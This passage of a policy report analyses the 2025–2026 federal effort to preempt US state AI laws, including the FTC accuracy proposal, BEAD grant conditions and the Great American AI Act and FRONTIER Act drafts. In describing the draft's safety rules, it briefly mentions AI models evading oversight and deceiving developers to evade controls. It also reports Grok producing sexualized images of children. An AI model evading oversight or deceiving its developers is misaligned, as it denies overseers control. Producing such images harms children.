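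In both cases a private company had sued first. WLF argues that the department would face greater difficulties in a case it brought alone, and that lawsuits are slow and deal with one law at a time. In November 2026 the department announced another AI task force to coordinate criminal and civil enforcement involving AI (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*). Its stated job is to police misuse of AI rather than to challenge state laws.

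### The FTC and the FCC

The order also tried to base preemption on statutes Congress had already passed. The FTC Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive" business practices. If a state law forced a company to deceive its customers, the company could not obey both laws, and the federal one would prevail.

The FTC missed its March 11 deadline for the policy statement. In late April a spokesman promised it "very soon," as Axios reported in *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026), but on July 1 the commission released only a proposed version. The commission reasons that AI companies have marketed their products as giving the best answer they can, so steering a model away from a correct answer without telling users can be deception, according to a summary by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026). In its announcement, the FTC (2026) said Colorado's law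 "appears to coerce companies into altering the output" of their models and that such a law is "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with federal regulation.

Bullock had already answered this argument. Colorado's law prohibited only differences in treatment that were already "unlawful," and it did not require false outputs. Even a company that altered its outputs would not be deceiving customers if it told them about the change. The FTC has apparently never used the ban on deception to preempt a state civil rights or consumer protection law. A policy statement generally can't preempt state law by itself, though a company could cite it in court.

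Some supporters of preemption also disliked the proposal. The R Street Institute agreed with the FTC about the patchwork of state laws but objected to "algorithmic speech policing" by a federal agency, and said a national framework was ultimately Congress's responsibility. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) compared the plan to the commission's 1978 attempt to limit television advertising of sugary foods to children, after which Congress curbed the agency's powers.

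Colorado's law was also an awkward example, because the state had already repealed it by the time *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) covered the proposal on July 13. The FTC's commissioners had voted 2–0 to seek comments on the proposal, titled *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), and the comment period closed on July 31. The FTC does not seem to have issued a final version by early December.

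The FCC's part had the weakest legal basis. The Communications Act lets the commission regulate telecommunications services, and an AI model is not one. Carr had said the FCC was "taking a look" at its powers, and the administration gave little more of an answer than that. Lawrence Spiwak strongly supports preemption but called the idea "a Quixotic exercise in futility" in a paper that Bullock quotes. In June the FCC was still waiting for the Commerce list, so its deadline had not begun to run.

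### The Commerce list and the broadband money

On February 19, two House Republicans on the committee, Gabe Evans of Colorado and Nick Langworthy of New York, wrote to Lutnick. Their letter urged Commerce to include on its list Colorado's law, the RAISE Act and a New York City ordinance on AI in hiring (Evans, 2026). They wrote as representatives of states with AI laws and did not claim to speak for the committee.

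Commerce did not publish the list by March 11. WLF found on June 22 that Commerce had still published neither the list nor the notice about broadband money, and there is no clear sign that it has published either since.

The order would make any state with a listed law ineligible for its share of about $21 billion in BEAD, the program that Cruz had tied to his version of the moratorium. States would not need this money for building networks and had hoped to spend these "non-deployment" funds on other purposes, but the Commerce agency that runs BEAD withdrew its approval in June 2025. As Bullock reads the last drafts of the Senate moratorium, they applied only to states that accepted part of a new $500 million. On that reading, the order went further than the drafts, and did so without a vote of Congress.

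The main legal objection is that Congress told Commerce how to divide the BEAD money but did not authorize it to withhold a state's share over unrelated policies. The Supreme Court also limits the federal government's use of grants to coerce states. In November 2025 a federal court in Rhode Island relied on both kinds of argument when it struck down the Transportation Department's attempt to make grants conditional on help with immigration enforcement.

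The administration claimed that state AI laws affect broadband, and the order requires the BEAD notice to explain how fragmented AI rules threaten "BEAD-funded deployments" and AI services that need fast networks. Bullock found this hard to take seriously, since a transparency rule for AI developers does not stop anyone from laying cable. The administration had a better argument in the BEAD statute, which requires courts to uphold the program's decisions unless they result from corruption, fraud or misconduct. States that sued might have won, but they could have waited years for the money.

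California and New York can afford to give up some broadband money and keep their laws. The threat would also have worked better on smaller, rural and mostly Republican states, which cannot give up the money as easily but were less likely to have passed the laws the White House objected to.

Commerce did not carry out the threat in the first half of 2026. Lutnick told a Senate committee in February that states would keep the funds, according to Stateside's *Broadband Funding Advances, Digital Equity Returns*. Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026) reports that Roth's agency postponed its guidance on March 6 to review the many comments it had received. By midyear Roth was promising guidance "this summer," and Stateside reported that it was still unclear how Commerce would enforce the AI condition. About 160 state legislators from both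 parties asked for the money to be released, Telecompetitor reported. There is no public report of a state losing BEAD funds over an AI law.

Even an unused threat can discourage legislators, and Axios reported in April that the White House was also calling legislators in Republican states to get AI bills changed. But the overall effect looks small. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found in June that states were increasingly regulating AI, six months after Trump had warned them not to.

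### What the carve-outs cover

Section 8(b) of the order is supposed to protect state laws on three subjects from preemption: child safety, AI computing and data center infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms), and state governments' own purchase and use of AI. It also allows for "other topics as shall be determined."

These carve-outs limit only the legislative recommendation that Sacks and Kratsios had to write. They do not apply to the task force, the Commerce list, the grant conditions, or the FCC and FTC, and they do not bind Congress. They also protect only "otherwise lawful" state laws, so the administration could still argue that a particular child safety law was unconstitutional.

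Some conservative commentators expected agencies to leave child safety laws alone anyway. Bullock doubted this, because the category is vague and states could rewrite many disputed laws to focus on children. The Minnesota case partly supports his doubt, since the Justice Department supported xAI even though the nudification ban protects children as well as adults. Children are an important part of the problem. According to Raw Story, the Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that xAI's chatbot Grok had produced about 23,000 sexualized images of children in 11 days.

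### The White House framework of March 20, 2026

The White House responded to section 8 of the order with its National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, asking Congress to "preempt state AI laws that impose undue burdens," as quoted by WLF. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026) described the other main requests. The White House wanted Congress to shield AI developers from lawsuits, override state laws on their liability, and ban government intervention in AI content. It also asked Congress not to require licenses for the material used to train models or create a new federal agency to write AI rules.

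A statute could do most of this, but the December order could not, because no executive order can cancel a state's liability law or give the FCC power over AI developers. Congress could also explicitly attach an AI condition to broadband grants, which would remove the objection that Commerce was inventing one. The request on content seems inconsistent with the FTC's later proposal, under which a federal agency would decide when a company had distorted its model's answers for ideological reasons.

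The "undue burdens" test also resembled the wording that led Blackburn to abandon the Senate compromise in 2025. Any bill would still have to define which burdens were undue and specify who would decide.

Axios called the framework more a list of priorities than a concrete plan. The White House left the drafting to Congress, where Republicans would need some Democratic votes in the Senate. Axios expected Republicans to have trouble fitting the whole framework into one bill that Democrats would support.

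## Did the committee produce a federal framework in 2026?

The committee does not seem to have released a federal framework of its own in 2026. Guthrie endorsed the White House's proposal in March. In June, four committee members and two colleagues published the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft that would have overridden some state laws for three years. Its lead sponsors turned part of it into a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. Neither had become law when Democrats won both chambers in November.

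### Guthrie's support for the White House framework

On March 20, the day the White House published its framework, Guthrie, Speaker Mike Johnson, Scalise and the chairmen of the Judiciary and Science committees promised to act on it. They wrote that "Congress must take action" if the country was to beat China in AI (House Judiciary Committee, *House Will Work to Implement National AI Framework*, 2026).

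Guthrie's committee would have had the main responsibility for any such bill in the House. But when a reporter asked about its role in the effort, a committee spokesman pointed to Guthrie's essay from earlier in the year on his AI priorities, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. The first detailed House text came from individual members.

### Who wrote the Great American AI Act

Obernolte and Trahan released the 269-page draft on June 4 with two Republicans, Scott Franklin of Florida and Erin Houchin of Indiana, and two Democrats, Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia and Scott Peters of California. All but Franklin and Subramanyam sat on Energy and Commerce. IAPP noted that the two lead sponsors were prominent members of Bilirakis's subcommittee but held no leadership post on the committee. Neither Guthrie nor Bilirakis sponsored the draft.

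According to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), Obernolte had looked for a Democratic partner for months. Trahan wrote that Anthropic's April announcement of Mythos, an AI model with unusually strong hacking abilities, moved her to support the bill. The draft also put federal rules and preemption in the same bill, which largely met her 2025 objection that a moratorium would let Congress delay.

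### What the draft offered in exchange for preemption

The heaviest duties would fall on "large frontier developers," companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train the most powerful models. They would have to publish and follow a plan for handling catastrophic risk, which the draft defined as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*. The plan would also have to cover risks from a company's internal use of its models, including a model evading oversight.

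Every six months, an outside auditor would check whether the company was obeying the law and whether its precautions were adequate. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department, would license the auditors. Developers would report serious safety incidents to CAISI within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone was in imminent danger. Fines could reach $1 million a day. The draft authorized $100 million a year for CAISI, which was receiving $15 million at the time, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026).

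In return, states could not "establish, continue in effect, or enforce" any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. States could still enforce laws on the use or deployment of AI and general laws on subjects such as civil rights and privacy, and people could still bring product liability claims.

The bar would expire after three years, as would the audit and transparency rules, according to *US Federal*, an analysis from the law firm DLA Piper (Samp, Tobey and colleagues, 2026). Trahan's office argued that the expiry date would force Congress to stay engaged. It probably would have done so better than the ten-year moratorium, since companies would have been under federal rules in the meantime.

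The draft would still have overridden more state regulation than it replaced. California's AB 2013 requires developers of any size to post summaries of their training data. The draft would have overridden that law and required transparency reporting only from the most advanced developers. California's SB 942 requires large AI companies to mark AI-generated images, audio and video. The draft would have overridden part of that law and left marking to voluntary federal standards.

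### What would have happened to SB 53 and a hiring law

The 2025 moratorium and the June 2026 draft would have affected California's SB 53 and a hypothetical state law on AI in hiring differently. The hypothetical law requires employers to tell applicants when AI screens them, and developers to test hiring models for bias before releasing them.

| State rule | House moratorium, 2025 | June 2026 draft |
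|---|---|---|
| SB 53's safety rules for AI developers | California could not enforce them for ten years, and no federal rules would replace them | Federal law would override them for three years and impose similar rules |
| Employers must disclose AI screening | The state could not enforce this for ten years | The rule would probably stand |
| Developers must test hiring models before release | The state could not enforce this for ten years | Federal law would probably override this for three years without an equivalent rule |

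SB 53 was still a bill when the House passed the moratorium, under which California could have enacted it but not enforced it. The June draft would have kept most of SB 53's substance. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Roll Call pointed out that the text did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

In some ways the federal draft was stronger than SB 53. California does not require outside audits, and Bullock complained that xAI satisfied SB 53 with a "barebones" plan. The draft would have let the Commerce Department set minimum standards for such plans. But its definition of a safety incident omitted cases where a model deceives its developer to evade controls, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. It also lacked California's requirement that companies give employees an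 anonymous internal way to report dangers.

State attorneys general could have helped enforce the federal rules. But the federal government could have displaced a state's lawsuit by filing its own, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

The hiring law is harder to judge. The moratorium clearly covered it as a rule on "automated decision systems." The June draft protected laws on the use of AI, so a disclosure rule for employers would probably have survived. The testing rule was probably at risk, because the draft defined "development" to include training a model and evaluating whether it is safe to deploy. The Future of Privacy Forum noted that many state laws combine both kinds of duty. The draft would have left courts to separate them.

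A state might try to save the testing rule by rewriting it to ban employers from using untested models. Bullock doubted that courts would accept this. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court held that federal law overrode a California ban on selling certain pork because the ban "functions as a command to slaughterhouses." A ban on using untested models could likewise function as a command to developers. Bullock thought the draft would "almost certainly" preempt Colorado's SB 189, the narrower law that replaced the state's original rules on algorithmic discrimination.

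Lawyers disagreed about how far this reasoning went. Samp and colleagues expected laws on companion chatbots to survive. Bullock was less sure, because complying with some of them might require a company to train its model differently. No existing preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating," so there was no direct precedent.

### The objections and the sponsors' replies

The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, saying it "does not meet the enormity of the moment" (quoted by Bullock). Bullock thought this was unfair to the draft's federal rules, which he considered the best anyone had proposed. But he opposed the draft as written, mainly because of the new laws it would keep states from passing in 2027, 2028 and 2029, when AI might be much more dangerous. He would have accepted a bill that overrode only state laws on catastrophic risk and replaced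 them with stronger federal ones.

Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn a minimum standard into a maximum. His group had already begun advertising against preemption in Trahan's state. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, another safety group, praised the attention to catastrophic risk but said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts." He thought the draft failed that test, and its treatment of AB 2013 and SB 942 shows why.

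On June 16, more than 200 state legislators from 42 states asked Congress to remove the preemption clause. They included 104 Democrats and 98 Republicans, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). The legislators wrote that the clause could reach laws on models trained on copyrighted works or child abuse material, and that technology companies would "almost certainly weaponize" it in court. Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* quotes their complaint that the bill would override state laws "without implementing a federal framework to replace current state protections." The complaint was wrong about laws like SB 53, but it reasonably described what would happen to a state rule on biased hiring models.

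Trahan replied that the plan reshaped state power without removing it. The federal government would govern how companies build models, and states would still deal with discrimination, deception and harm to consumers. The division is sensible in principle, but it does not help a state that wants developers to fix a biased model before anyone uses it. Bullock reported that Trahan's office signaled it might strengthen the draft's audit and whistleblower sections.

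The draft lacked child safety rules. A spokesperson for Obernolte told The Daily Signal that he wanted Congress to protect children in separate legislation (*Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*). Energy and Commerce was already working on the children's bills that Bilirakis's subcommittee had advanced in December. Houchin said the draft preserved "the ability of states and parents to protect children" (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). But Bullock thought it would preempt Texas's ban on developing AI systems with the intention of producing child sexual abuse material.

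The draft also had critics on the right and in industry. Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, called preemption a "non-starter," the Washington Examiner reported. NetChoice, a technology trade group, generally supported the effort but objected to the "aggressive auditing regime." The leaders of the American Federation of Teachers and a flight attendants' union gave the draft a "hard no."

### The White House's separate talks with Blackburn

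Within about a week of the draft's release, the White House was negotiating with senators over a different package. Blackburn, whose withdrawal had ended the 2025 compromise, led the talks. Her spokesperson told Axios (*Scoop*) that the package would combine AI preemption with the Senate's Kids Online Safety Act, age verification requirements and the NO FAKES Act, a bill against unauthorized digital imitations of people. The spokesperson said it was not a "blanket pre-emption" of AI or child safety laws.

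Because the White House was offering Blackburn much of what she had asked for in July 2025, Axios concluded that the Obernolte–Trahan draft was not the likely vehicle for AI policy in that Congress. Blackburn's version might have been easier to pass in the Senate, but it would have had trouble in Guthrie's committee, whose Republicans had advanced a weaker Kids Online Safety Act that lacked the duty of care in hers.

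### The June hearing and the FRONTIER Act

Bilirakis held a hearing on technology bills on June 30. He said the country had to "remain at the forefront of innovation" in AI and other new technologies, and that both parties could agree on these issues. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *CMT Subcommittee Holds Legislative Hearing on American Economic Competitiveness* (2026) describes exchanges about Chinese open-source AI and American biomanufacturing, but does not mention preemption or the Great American AI Act.

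The next day, Guthrie said more directly that Congress needed to produce a workable AI framework before the end of the year, and that the recent bipartisan House proposal could be a good starting point (Whitford, 2026, *US Rep. Guthrie says 'don't count out' AI regulatory framework this year*). This was apparently his clearest public encouragement of the draft, though he did not endorse it.

On July 23 Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, with Franklin, Trahan and three other original cosponsors. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, described it as a stand-alone bill drawn from the Great American AI Act. The bill kept the audits, incident reports and risk assessments for advanced AI, with requirements that varied by developer size. It left out the larger draft's many other subjects, such as education.

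The sponsors said the bill would set uniform national standards and avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). That implies some preemption, but how much is unclear. In September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) still described an Obernolte–Trahan measure, possibly the June draft, that would preempt state laws on AI development for three years.

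Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the House that summer, but none had reached the floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). It is unclear whether Energy and Commerce approved them, or whether any would preempt state law. The article mentions a measure with transparency, incident-reporting and audit rules, which resembles the FRONTIER Act, but the resemblance does not establish that the committee had voted on Obernolte's bill.

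By then the bill's prospects were poor. Trump wrote on September 14 that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and Johnson said the next day that AI companies "can self-police." Democrats were also split. House Minority Leader Hakeem Jeffries cited Trahan's work as an example of his party's work on AI, but some Democrats disliked the preemption clause. In the Senate, Cantwell opposed preemption if the federal standard was too weak, and Thune was preparing a separate bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat.

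Republican leaders could have tried again to put preemption in the annual defense bill. It is unclear whether they did, and by early December there seem to have been no public reports of preemption language in the 2026 bill.

### What the midterms changed

Democrats won both chambers in the November 3 elections and will take control on January 3, 2027. Guthrie will then lose the chairmanship and the power to decide which bills the committee considers. Pallone, the committee's senior Democrat, is expected to succeed him. Keith (2026), in *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections*, reported on November 23 that Democrats were preparing to take over the committee.

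Pallone opposed both the 2025 moratorium and the attempt to pass preemption through the defense bill. He does not seem to have said since then whether he would accept preemption in exchange for strong federal rules. He may not oppose it in every case, since he sponsored a 2022 data privacy bill that would have overridden many state privacy laws. In July 2026 he threatened a nationwide moratorium on building data centers if Democrats won the House and the technology still lacked guardrails, according to *Pallone plots data center crackdown* (Siegel, 2026).

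Axios predicted in June that a Democratic House would probably work from the party's own AI framework and concede less on preemption, and Trahan has already moved in that direction. Her revised FRONTIER Act would not override stronger state laws, the newsletter Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), so California could keep any parts of SB 53 that go further than the federal law. Unlike the June draft, the revision would let the government block dangerous models, but it sets no binding federal safety standards. It also gives up most of what Republicans had wanted from the June bargain. To become law, it would still need Trump's signature or enough votes in both chambers to override a veto.
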